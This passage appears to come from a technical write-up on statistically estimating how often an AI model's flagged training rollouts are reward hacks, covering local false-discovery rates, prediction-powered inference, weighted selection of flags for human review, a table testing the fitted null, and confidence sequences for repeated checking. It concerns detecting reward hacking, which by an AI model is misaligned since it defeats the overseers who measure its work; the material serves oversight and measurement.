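The developer can combine a fitted null with labels by using one minus each flag's local fdr as the prediction in PPI. Fitting the null uses no labels, so these predictions meet PPI's condition. If the null is right, the predictions average 32% and the labels hardly change the estimate. If the fitted width is 0.95 instead of 1, they average 45%, but the correction from the labelled flags subtracts about 13 points, which brings the estimate back to about 32%.

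The local fdr accounts for about a third of the variation in whether a flag is a hack. Using it would cut the number of labels needed by about a third, according to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). With 100 labels, the margin of error would shrink from 9 points to about 7.

The local fdr can also guide which flags to read. Labelling a flag that is 50% likely to be honest is more informative than labelling one that is 99% likely, so the developer could select each flag with a probability proportional to √(local fdr × (1 − local fdr)). Every flag needs a nonzero chance of selection, and each label must count in inverse proportion to that chance. Without this weighting, the estimate would be biased towards the scores that reviewers read most.

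Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, similarly use a model's uncertainty to choose cases to label, one at a time, and update the predictions as labels arrive. Their method usually beat an earlier one that accepted or skipped cases in a fixed order, but the extra adaptivity sometimes made it less efficient than simpler methods. In the running example, choosing flags by local fdr reduces the margin only from 7.4 points to 7.2. Ameur and colleagues likewise found that the variance under uniform sampling was only about 8% higher than under the best possible allocation.

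Using scores to choose which rollouts to label helps far more when estimating the hack rate of a whole batch, because most rollouts are obviously not hacks. At Pinterest, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations when it was weighted by a risk score. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, this weighting narrowed the interval by 46%, but a much steeper weighting made it almost three times as wide, because a few labels then accounted for most of the total weight.

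The same labels can test the fitted null. The table splits 100 labels among the score bands used earlier, roughly following the square-root rule, and shows how many hacks each of two nulls predicts.

| z-value | Flags labelled | Hacks predicted, correct null | Hacks predicted, width 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 to 2.0 | 20 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 42 | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 23 | 10.3 | 14.0 |
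| 3.0 to 3.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Above 3.5 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 46 |

Reviewers would confirm about 32 hacks, give or take four, so 100 labels would usually reveal a 5% error in the null's width. The bands also help identify the cause of an error. A null that is too narrow overpredicts hacks mainly at scores below 3. If reviewers instead find many honest rollouts above 3.5, where both nulls predict almost none, the likelier cause is honest work that looks like cheating. A developer who adjusts the null to match the labels needs new labels to check the adjusted null.

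An ordinary 95% interval can be unreliable if reviewers stop reading as soon as the answer looks clear. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 episodes and recalculated the interval after each episode. It contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of audits. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%. Developers should either use a confidence sequence or fix the number of labels before review starts.
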